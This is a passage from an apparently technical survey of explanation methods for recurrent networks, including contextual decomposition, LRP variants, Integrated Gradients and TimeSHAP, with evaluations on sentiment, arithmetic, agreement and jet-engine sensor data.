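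$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\big]$$

For tanh(2 + 1), this gives 0.599 and 0.396, which add up to the output of 0.995. At most four terms are involved, so there are at most 24 orders. Murdoch and colleagues got better results by always putting the bias first, which further reduces the number of orders.

Each gate is now a sum of a phrase part, a bias part and a part from the rest of the sentence, and so is the cell input $z_t$. With superscripts p and b for the phrase and bias parts, multiplying out the cell update and keeping only the products that belong to the phrase gives

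$$\beta^c_t = (f^p_t + f^b_t)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} \;+\; i^p_t\odot z^p_t \;+\; i^p_t\odot z^b_t \;+\; i^b_t\odot z^p_t$$

All other products go to $\gamma^c_t$, including the product of two biases. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole, because splitting it brought no improvement. They divide $\tanh(c_t)$ between $\beta^c_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ by the same averaging and multiply both shares by $o_t$.

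### One update, reading "good" after "not"

In a simple example, a network reads "not good", and the chosen phrase is "good". One memory cell is still empty when the network reads "good", and all biases are zero. The hidden state left by "not" comes from other cells and affects only this cell's input gate. Before squashing, the gate receives 1 from "good" and −2 from "not", and the cell input receives 1 from "good".

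The gate's value is σ(−1) = 0.269. Averaging over the two orders gives "good" a share of 0.190 and "not" a share of −0.421. The remaining 0.5 is the gate's value without any input, σ(0), and counts as the bias part. The cell input is tanh(1) = 0.762, all of it due to "good". The cell state therefore splits into

- β: (0.190 + 0.5) × 0.762 = 0.526
- γ: −0.421 × 0.762 = −0.321

and their sum, 0.205, is what the cell actually stores. With an output gate of 0.9 and an output weight of 1, "good" scores 0.448 and the remainder −0.266, for a class score of 0.182. If we choose the whole phrase "not good" instead, it scores 0.182. "Not" by itself scores 0 because it puts nothing into this cell. The interaction is 0.182 − 0.448 − 0 = −0.266, which is the effect of "not" closing the gate on "good". LRP with the signal-take-all rule would give "good" the entire 0.182 and "not" nothing.

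The score for "good" still depends partly on "not". Without a preceding word, the cell would have stored 0.557 rather than 0.526. Jin and colleagues trace this to the averaging step, which uses the γ part to compute the phrase's share. In *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, Saphra and Lopez (2020) note a related problem with checking the method. In their language model, the two parts added up to the network's output with an error below 0.001%, but this does not show whether the output was divided correctly between them.

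### Tests on film and business reviews

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where it reached 87.2% accuracy, and another on Yelp reviews, where it reached 95.4%. They began with single words, comparing each word's score with its coefficient in a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up evidence from words regardless of their order. The table gives the correlations.

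| Method | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 |
| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 |
| Gradient × input | 0.375 | 0.336 |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Cell decomposition, an earlier method, divides an LSTM's output among the input words. Cell decomposition outperformed contextual decomposition on Yelp, so the results for single words give little reason to prefer the newer method.

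Results were clearer for phrases whose sentiment differs from that of the surrounding text. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also searched the film reviews for phrases that made up between one and two thirds of a review and whose human label was the opposite of the review's. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, using a statistic that runs from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, occlusion 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33 and cell decomposition 0. Integrated gradients scored 87% of the positive phrases as negative.

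For negation, they collected phrases of fewer than ten words, such as "isn't very interesting" and "isn't a bad film", and computed the interaction as in the worked example. Interactions that turned a phrase negative were clearly separate from those that turned it positive, and both lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. When interactions were computed by occlusion instead, the two groups overlapped around zero. Similar negations also had similar β vectors, and the nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull" and "n't drag". This LSTM had apparently learned something about negated negative words, which the five-class film-review network had hardly learned.

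### Whether a linear model is a fair yardstick

Arras and colleagues object to the comparison with logistic regression because a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and context, cannot show what a word should contribute in a network that uses both. If an LSTM treats "favorite" differently after "used to be", a faithful score may have to differ from the linear coefficient. They extend the objection to phrases, because neither human phrase labels nor the scores of a linear model built on short phrases account for the rest of the sentence.

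The objection seems right, even though Murdoch and colleagues presented the word comparison only as a basic check. Their linear model was just four percentage points less accurate than the LSTM on film reviews, so the two may well use much of the same evidence, but models can reach similar accuracy using different evidence.

A simple baseline from Jin and colleagues also makes the phrase results less impressive. They fed each phrase to an LSTM without the rest of the sentence and used the output as the phrase's score. These scores had a correlation of 0.559 with human phrase labels, compared with 0.473 for contextual decomposition and 0.490 for occlusion. A method may therefore agree with such labels mostly by ignoring the rest of the sentence, even though it is supposed to explain how the network processed the whole sentence.

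The deletion test is better evidence. The method's word scores came close to those of LRP in that test, but it did not measure the interactions. Contextual decomposition also failed on a small LSTM trained to subtract, where the correct relevances are known.

### Choosing which interactions to count

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) let researchers choose how to assign interactions for each question. Their generalised contextual decomposition divides the cell update into 15 products, five of which Murdoch and colleagues had assigned to the phrase. Jumelet and colleagues saw a problem with this assignment for grammar. In "The boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between help determine when that information is output. If every interaction with those words is assigned to the remainder, the subject gets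 too little credit.

They therefore credit the phrase when other words control a gate on its signal, but not when the phrase controls a gate on the signal from other words. The table shows how the standard assignments differ.

| Source of the gate's value | Source of the signal | Murdoch and colleagues | Jumelet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase or bias | Phrase | Phrase | Phrase |
| Phrase | Bias | Phrase | Phrase |
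| Other words | Phrase | Remainder | Phrase |
| Phrase | Other words | Remainder | Remainder |
| Bias | Bias | Remainder | Phrase, while the network is reading it |

Jumelet and colleagues took the third row from the signal-take-all rule. In the earlier example, it would move the −0.321 from the remainder to "good", leaving "good" with the 0.205 that the cell stored. This is useful for following a subject to its verb, but it again hides the effect of "not".

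They also split the output gate, and they averaged over all orders instead of putting the bias first, because a bias that always comes first gets too large a share. A different set of interactions gives the score of the biases without any input words, and another gives the score of a phrase without its interactions with the biases.

### Singular and male as defaults

Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer, trained on Wikipedia. In sentences like the one about the boys, they checked whether the singular or plural verb scored higher. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the full network and for three partial scores.

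| Subject, noun in between | Full network | Subject | Biases only | Subject without bias interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

Using only its biases, the network predicts a singular verb almost every time, so singular is its default. To predict a plural verb, it needs evidence from the subject, which is so reliable that discarding everything else raises accuracy to 100%. The default does not follow verb frequency, since the plural forms used in the test were more than five times as common in the training data as the singular forms.

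For gender, Jumelet and colleagues used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", and compared the scores of "he" and "she" as the next word. When both people were clearly female, the full network scored "he" higher in only 1.2% of sentences. When only stereotypes suggested that both were female, through jobs such as nurse or housekeeper, it scored "he" higher in 84.6%. With the bias terms alone, "he" scored higher in every sentence. The default here is also the more common word, as "he" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training data. But frequency alone does not seem to determine the default.

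The claim that the biases store the default depends on the decomposition, but the 84.6% does not, because it comes from the unmodified network. In simple sentences with a singular subject, removing bias interactions left 69.7% of choices correct in one version of the decomposition, but only 7.7% in the version where the bias came first in every order. Both versions suggest a singular default, but they give very different estimates of how much of it lies in the biases.

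### Cost and later extensions

Each word or phrase needs its own forward pass. Scoring every word of a 20-word sentence takes 20 passes, compared with two for LRP, and scoring every continuous phrase in it takes 210.

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, adapted the method to image networks and added a search that starts from single words and extends promising phrases one word at a time. In one misclassified review, the search found a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a longer negative one, both scored correctly until they were joined. Singh and colleagues also asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two networks from their explanations. For film reviews, the students did better than chance only with the phrase hierarchy or the original contextual decomposition, and the difference between those two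 was not significant. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the modified scoring rules had a correlation of 0.186 with human phrase labels on an LSTM, compared with 0.473 for the original method.

Jin and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on context by replacing up to ten neighbouring words with samples from a language model and averaging the results. On the LSTM, this raised the correlation to 0.566, barely above the 0.559 from feeding in the phrase alone. The gain was much larger on BERT, a Transformer, where the correlation was 0.307 for contextual decomposition and 0.663 for occlusion with sampled contexts. However, averaging over contexts measures a phrase's usual effect rather than its effect in the given sentence.

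Saphra and Lopez used the interactions to study grammar. They measured how much the joint contribution of two words differed from the sum of their separate contributions, relative to the size of the joint contribution. In an LSTM language model, pairs of words closer in the grammatical structure of a sentence generally interacted more, even among pairs with the same number of words between them.

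The scores can also guide training. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalized an image classifier for giving weight to coloured patches that appeared in about half of the benign skin images and in none of the cancerous ones. On test images without patches, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Removing the images with patches from the training data gave 0.59, so the penalty had only a small advantage over this simpler method.

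Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, applied the method to a Transformer's internal parts instead of phrases in the input. They tracked the output of one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in a text, and measured its effect on later heads. This let them find the group of heads responsible for a task in seconds, where an established search method often took hours. On three tasks, the results agreed closely with groups that researchers had found by hand, although the manual groups reproduced the model's behaviour better than automatic ones of the same size. Their measure of one head's effect on another ignores sign, so it does not distinguish a head that supports another from one that works against it.

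## Relevance methods tested on an LSTM that adds and subtracts

Nobody knows how much each word in a real sentence contributed to a network's output, so neither the deletion test nor human phrase labels can show whether a relevance score is correct. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues therefore trained small LSTMs to do arithmetic. If a network computes 0.8 − 0.6, the 0.8 should have a relevance of 0.8, the 0.6 a relevance of −0.6, and all other inputs zero. Every input in every sequence then has a known correct score. By contrast, according to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), several synthetic tests for tabular data specify only which features matter overall.

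### Two numbers in a sequence

The task is a variant of the adding problem, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had used to test long-range memory. The input at each step has two components, one of which is always zero. Two randomly chosen steps, $a$ and $b$, have their number in the first component, and all other steps have theirs in the second. The network has to output $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$ and ignore the other numbers. A shortened example looks like this:

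| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second component | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The correct output is 1.4 for addition and 0.2 for subtraction. In the original adding problem, separate marker inputs indicate the two numbers. Arras and colleagues left these markers out because it is unclear how much relevance they should receive.

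Each network has one memory cell and a linear output without a bias. The cell input and the three gates each have two input weights, one recurrent weight and one bias, and the output weight brings the total to 17 parameters. The training set had 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and the test set had 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All numbers had absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and only the addition task included negative numbers. Only about half of the training runs for addition and a third of those for subtraction reached a mean squared error below 0.0001. Arras and colleagues collected 50 such networks for each task. Because these networks are accurate, large errors in the relevances must come from the explanation method.

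### Which methods pass

The table shows the average correlation, in percent, between each number and its relevance, and the share of all absolute relevance that fell on steps $a$ and $b$. For subtraction, a perfect method would score 100, −100 and 100.

| Method | Addition: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share | Subtraction: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | >99.9, >99.9 | >99.9 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
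| Gradient × input | >99.9, >99.9 | 99.7 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | >99.9, >99.9 | 99.8 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | >99.9, >99.9 | 99.9 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
| LRP, half | 29.0, 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute | 7.0, 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |

Four methods explained addition almost perfectly, but only signal-take-all LRP and gradient × input also explained subtraction. On subtraction, the absolute and proportional rules gave the two numbers no more relevance than an even spread across the sequence would have, which is about 15% because the numbers occupy two of 13 or 14 steps.

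On subtraction, the relevances that occlusion and contextual decomposition gave to $n_a$ and $n_b$ also did not add up to the network's output. The mean squared error was 0.05, compared with about 0.04 for relevances that always summed to zero and less than 0.001 for the two successful methods. The results for contextual decomposition also varied widely among the 50 networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the correlation with $n_a$. Its success therefore depended on the weights each network learned, even though all the networks computed nearly the same function.

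### Why subtraction is harder

Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.6 in the example leaves the sum at 1.4 but changes the difference from 0.2 to −0.2. A network can add without keeping track of order. To subtract, it has to treat the same number differently depending on whether another relevant number came before it, and an LSTM does this through its gates.

Arras and colleagues attribute occlusion's errors to the out-of-sample problem. Occluding one of the two relevant numbers leaves a sequence with only one, which never occurs in training. The network never learned what to output in that case, so the change in its output need not equal the missing number's contribution. However, occlusion assigned about three quarters of the relevance to the other steps, and occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in the sequence. The occluded step then has an input of (0, 0), which also never occurs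 in training and may disturb the gates too.

They suspect that the error in contextual decomposition comes from saturated gates, whose values are so close to 0 or 1 that their inputs hardly affect them. Suppose a gate receives 6 from the chosen number and 6 from the rest of the sequence. Its value is practically 1, and it would still be 0.998 if either contribution were missing. The method averages over both orders of adding the contributions, which still assigns 0.25 of the gate's value to each. It then multiplies these shares by the signal, so the error passes into the cell state.

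Gradient × input has an advantage in this test because the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. The derivative of $n_a - n_b$ is 1 with respect to $n_a$ and −1 with respect to $n_b$. A network that computes the difference accurately should have nearly the same derivatives, whatever its gates do. The test therefore does not expose the method's main weakness, which appears where the output levels off, as in the earlier example of $\tanh(2+1)$.

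### From one memory cell to larger networks

Arras and colleagues call the test "necessary (though not sufficient)" for trusting a method on harder problems. The deletion test on film reviews supports the claim that the arithmetic test is not sufficient, since gradient × input did much worse on the reviews than signal-take-all LRP.

The claim that passing is necessary is less well supported. Contextual decomposition and occlusion failed at subtraction but did well on film reviews. Occlusion did well on the reviews partly because the deletion test favours it. A missing word may also be much less unusual for a network trained on varied sentences than a missing number is for one trained only on inputs with exactly two numbers. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues claim more cautiously that a method that fails on the smallest possible LSTM is generally less suitable.

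They also report that signal-take-all gets worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM has more memory cells. With a single cell, the numbers have to enter through the cell input, which receives relevance under this rule. A larger network may store a number's value in its gates, which receive no relevance. The same can happen on the addition task if all the numbers are positive. The rule's near-perfect scores therefore depend partly on the networks being small.

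In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) examined more complex computations by setting LSTM weights by hand instead of training them. Two of the networks perfectly solve the same task of deciding whether a string contains one of four pairs of letters, such as an "a" followed at any distance by a "b". One network counts letters and pairs. The other tracks a single state and clears its memory cells at every step. Hao repeatedly deleted the most relevant letter until no pair was left, and recorded the share of the string deleted. The best possible result was 43%, and random deletion needed 96%.

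| Method | Counting network | State-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 62 | 53 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64 | 96 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 96 |

On the state-tracking network, the two methods that had passed the subtraction test were no better than chance, because they gave relevance only to the last letter. Occlusion did best, although this is again a kind of deletion test. Even on the counting network, LRP gave relevance only to the "b" in "acb". The "a" only determines whether the "b" adds to the count of pairs, and signal-take-all ignores this kind of effect.

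Hao found another problem with LRP in a network that counts up and down to check whether a string has more "a"s than "b"s. Once the network has read equal numbers of each, its cell state returns to zero, and LRP gives zero relevance to every letter so far. This happened in 99.8% of test strings when the gates were almost exactly at 1. Making the gates less saturated, with values of about 0.982, reduced this to 0.2% but lowered the network's accuracy to 90%.

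Trained LSTMs may not resemble these hand-built ones, whose gates are extremely saturated. But as Hao points out, we usually don't know what kind of computation a trained network has learned, so we can't tell in advance whether a given method suits it.

### Hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement

Testing relevance methods on trained text classifiers requires another source of correct answers. Human annotation is a poor one because annotators may overlook evidence that the network uses. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. A classifier probably learns to associate the name with electronics, but a human annotator did not mark it as relevant.

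Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested relevance methods in two ways that don't need annotation. They made hybrid documents by shuffling sentences from different texts and joining ten at a time. If the network assigns such a document to the electronics group, the word a method ranks as most relevant should come from an electronics post. For grammar, they trained a network to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is correct, the top-ranked word should be the verb's subject. The table shows how often each method's top word met these conditions for an LSTM, in percent.

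| Method | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91 | 79 | 86 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 93 | 83 | 67 |
| Occlusion, one word | 74 | 60 | 86 |
| Occlusion, three words | 93 | 74 | 71 |
| Gradient × input | 81 | 59 | 73 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 27 |

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the network on 3,000 short excerpts from the text and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. It did best on newsgroup posts, but on subject-verb agreement it barely beat always choosing the word before the verb, which is the subject 66% of the time. Its excerpts have at most six words, so it cannot detect a dependency between words further apart. The random score on Yelp is high because there are only two classes and most sentences in a hybrid review come from reviews of the predicted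 class.

LRP is near the top in all three columns, which supports the result from the arithmetic task. The occlusion results match the arithmetic task less closely. One-word occlusion equalled LRP on agreement, even though agreement often depends on a distant word, but it did much worse on hybrid documents. Poerner and colleagues relate such failures to texts with more relevant words than the method removes at once. If ten words support a class, removing one may change little. Removing three at a time helped on hybrid documents but lowered the score on agreement.

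### When the supposed answer is wrong

In these tests, unlike in the arithmetic task, the words that matter are assumed rather than known. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already indicates a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, but they consider comparisons between methods valid.

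*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) shows how wrong the assumption can be. Using signal-take-all LRP on a large LSTM language model, Hao found that the subject had the highest absolute relevance in 65% of simple sentences such as "The senators laugh". In sentences such as "The farmers smile and swim", the figure was only 25%, although the model chose the correct verb form 99% of the time. Much of the relevance went to "smile" and "and". Since "smile" is already plural, the model can copy its number without finding the subject. A test that expects the subject to have the highest relevance would count this as an error of the explanation method, even though LRP may well have described the model correctly.

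Errors in a benchmark's labels also affect a method's score. When Arras and colleagues built their subject-verb agreement test for Transformers, they found that an earlier benchmark had always labelled the first subject in the sentence as correct, even if it belonged to another verb. Correcting the labels raised one method's score on the small version of GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81. Gradient × input had succeeded at subtraction in the LSTM, but in the new test on the same GPT-2 model it placed the subject among the two most relevant tokens in 26% of cases, compared with 28% for random scores.

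To get real text in which the important tokens were known, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens into film reviews and online comments and let these tokens determine the label. In one version a single token determined the label, in another it did so only if a certain second token was present, and in a third the label depended on the order of two tokens. Networks trained on the modified texts classified almost all such texts correctly, while networks trained on the original data were right only half the time, so the inserted tokens must have been decisive.

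For an LSTM, gradient × input always found the inserted token when the shortcut was a single token. When the shortcut was an ordered pair, 81–92% of the method's top two words were the inserted tokens, depending on the dataset. This fell to 35–76% when one token depended on the presence of another. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success with the simplest shortcut is weak evidence of success with slightly more complex ones. They did not test LRP. On BERT, gradient × input found only 29–59% of the tokens across all the versions, while the length of the gradient found 87–100%. On the LSTM, the length of the gradient found only about half of the tokens in most cases.

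Time series pose an added difficulty because a method has to identify both the right time step and the right variable. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) tested relevance methods on synthetic series with several architectures, including recurrent networks. It found the methods generally unreliable, mainly because they mixed up the importance of time steps with the importance of variables. Scoring each time step first and then the variables within it improved the results substantially. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) also uses synthetic data. It generates four-channel series in which the inputs that drive the forecast are known, so it can score explanations without altering any inputs.

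## Relevance maps for aircraft engine sensors

Explaining a prediction from aircraft engine data requires identifying both a sensor and a time, as with other time series that have several variables. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) is the standard public dataset for this problem. For each cycle of a simulated turbofan engine's operation, it contains noisy readings from 21 sensors and three operational settings. Each engine works normally at first and then develops a fault. The training series run until the engine fails, while the test series stop earlier. The task is to predict the remaining useful life (RUL), the number of cycles left before failure.

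Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small LSTMs on these data and tested the resulting relevance maps in *Do RUL explanations hold up?* Each LSTM reads a window of an engine's last 30 cycles. Seven of the sensors have constant readings, according to *Remaining Useful Life Prediction for Aircraft Engines using LSTM* (2024). Without them, a window has 30 × 14 = 420 cells, each holding one sensor's reading at one cycle. On the simplest part of the data, which has one operating condition and one type of fault, the LSTM's root mean squared error was 15.5 cycles. The official score penalizes late warnings more than early ones. Overestimating an engine's remaining life by ten cycles adds 1.72 penalty points, and underestimating it by ten adds 1.16.

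### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to avoid the near-zero scores that gradient × input gives where the output has levelled off. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

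In the earlier example of $\tanh(2+1)$, the gradient at the actual input is only 0.01, but its average along the line from a baseline of zero to that input is 0.332. The inputs receive scores of 0.663 and 0.332, the same shares as under LRP, which add up to the output of 0.995. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

In practice, one divides the line into $m$ equal steps and averages the gradient at their end points $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the last of which is the actual input. With $g_i$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$, the score is

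$$R_i \approx \frac{g_i(p_1) + g_i(p_2) + \dots + g_i(p_m)}{m}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

With 24 steps, the tanh example gives 0.622 and 0.311, a total that is about 6% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps, but 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. Nguyen and colleagues used 24 steps and do not report checking the total.

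The baseline was zero, which stands for an average reading because every sensor had been rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores therefore account for the difference between the real engine's forecast and the forecast for an imaginary engine whose sensors stay at their averages for 30 cycles. If the forecast were 90 cycles for the imaginary engine and 20 for the real one, the scores would add up to −70.

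Integrated Gradients also gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function, which LRP does not guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and proves uniqueness under other sets of assumptions.

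Even so, other methods can give answers as reasonable as those from Integrated Gradients. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline. Changing the inputs from zero to their actual values one at a time, and averaging over both orders, attributes 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

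### TimeSHAP

An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added. Contextual decomposition uses the same averaging inside the gates. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applies Shapley values to the whole input of a recurrent network. Until an input is added, TimeSHAP replaces it with its average value from the training data. To score a feature, such as a sensor, TimeSHAP adds or removes it at all time steps together. To score a time step, which it calls an event, it adds or removes all the features at that step together.

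Fourteen sensors have 16,384 on-off combinations, few enough to run all of them through the network. Thirty cycles have more than a billion, so TimeSHAP runs a sample and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs.

For long sequences, it also merges old events. It works backward from the latest event, each time dividing the sequence into an older and a newer part. The older part's Shapley value requires only four outputs:

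$$R_{\text{old}} = \tfrac12\big[f(\text{old}) - f(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{new})\big]$$

TimeSHAP treats the older part of the sequence as one event once the magnitude of its Shapley value falls below a threshold. Suppose a fraud detector's score is 0.02 with neither part, 0.03 with only the older part, 0.55 with only the newer part and 0.57 with both. The older part's Shapley value is then 0.015, which is below the threshold of 0.025 that Bento and colleagues used. Events within the older part can still have larger contributions of opposite sign that mostly cancel out.

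Bento and colleagues explained a bank's fraud detector based on a GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Merging old events cut the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14. It also reduced the standard deviation of the scores across repeated runs from 1.71 times their average to 0.98 times, which is still large. On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score. In one case it contributed almost nothing, because a change to the account settings, a login and two transactions already indicated fraud. The client's age also ranked high, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

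Neither Integrated Gradients nor TimeSHAP is clearly better for time series. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, compared them on MOMENT, a pretrained Transformer for forecasting. They counted how often replacing the past time steps that each method ranked highest changed the forecast substantially, and by more than replacing random or low-ranked ones. Integrated Gradients did better on financial data (84% against 68%) and epidemiological data (76% against 44%), while TimeSHAP did better on industrial data (99% against 84%) and weather data (65% against 49%).

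### Deletion and insertion on 40 engines

Nguyen and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion, which set three consecutive readings of one sensor to zero at a time, and with the attention weights of a small Transformer. They did not compute Shapley values for every cell because of the computation required. The table shows their results for 40 test engines.

| Method | Network | Deletion | Insertion | Agreement under noise | Agreement between LSTMs |
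|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 | 0.981 | 0.634 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 | 0.980 | 0.559 |
| Attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 | 0.982 | – |

For deletion, they zeroed the 20% of cells with the largest absolute relevance and measured the average change in the forecast, in cycles. For insertion, they started with a window of zeros and restored only those cells. The table gives the remaining distance from the original forecast for insertion, so a lower number is better there.

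A change of 35 cycles is more than twice the LSTM's typical error, so the deleted cells matter to the network. But there is no figure for deleting a random 20% of cells, so the result does not show how much of the change depends on choosing the right ones. The test also favours both methods somewhat, because they use the same replacement value as the test, zero.

The attention result comes from a different network, so it does not show how attention compares with the other two methods. The Transformer's forecast may change less when cells are deleted, whichever method selects them. Running Integrated Gradients on the Transformer would have separated the effect of the network from the effect of the method. The attention weights also score only time steps, so every sensor in a cycle gets the same score. Deleting the top 20% removes about six complete cycles and leaves every sensor's readings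 in the other 24, while Integrated Gradients can select almost all the readings of a few sensors. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a network at all, but Nguyen and colleagues are right that these weights should not be used to single out a sensor.

A repeat of the deletion test used one LSTM for each of the two parts of the data that have six operating conditions, with 20 engines per part. Occlusion moved the forecast by 61 and 52 cycles, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. Part of the change may have come from the replacement value, an average over six operating conditions that may not resemble any of them. The altered windows could therefore be especially unlike the network's training data.

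### Two LSTMs, two maps

To test stability, Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to each reading, with a standard deviation of 5% of the sensor's normal variation, and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps. It was about 0.98 for all three methods, so noise of this size barely changed the rankings. This doesn't show that the maps are accurate, because a map that didn't depend on the engine's readings at all would be perfectly stable. The attention map was as stable as the others even though its deletion result was much weaker.

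They also trained a second LSTM that differed only in its random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. For the same 40 engines, the two networks' maps had a rank correlation of 0.63 when made with Integrated Gradients and 0.56 when made with occlusion. These correlations cover all the cells, including many unimportant ones, so they do not show how often the same sensor would rank highest in both maps. They also come from only one pair of networks, so they cannot show how much agreement varies.

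The two LSTMs' relevance maps can disagree even if the explanations are correct. Integrated Gradients would give identical maps if the LSTMs computed the same function, so the two models must respond differently to at least some inputs. In the simulation that Saxena and colleagues described in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, all the sensor readings follow from losses of flow and efficiency in the engine's modules, so several sensors can carry much the same information. One LSTM may rely mainly on a pressure reading and the other on a temperature reading, and both can still forecast well.

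A relevance map describes the network and may not identify the faulty part of the engine. If the airline retrains its model, the map may highlight another sensor even though the engine has not changed. In the three engines closest to failure, Integrated Gradients gave most relevance to pressure and temperature sensors that fit the simulated compressor fault. Nguyen and colleagues treat these cases only as illustrations. They advise engineers to file a forecast with the model's accuracy, a deletion curve for the explanation method and the agreement between training runs. Comparing maps from several trained networks would also show which sensors come up repeatedly.

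*LioNets* (2021) shows the confusion this can cause. Its explanation method identified sensor 4 as the strongest reason for a low forecast on the same kind of engine data. Lowering that sensor's readings in the input raised the forecast from 25.0 to 33.6 cycles. This changed only the forecast, not the engine, but the paper concludes that it extended the component's life.

Other networks also commonly differ between training runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks for each of several settings and compared the explanations of those with similar accuracy. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement between the explanations more than changing the order of the training data or the units randomly switched off during training.

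Coarser explanations may be more stable. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports that route-planning networks for deliveries, when trained with different seeds, agreed on the most relevant stop only about half the time. In most versions of the model, they agreed on the most relevant family of features in 81–99% of cases, but in some versions only about 63%. Adding up relevance for each engine component might therefore give more stable results than naming single sensors, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

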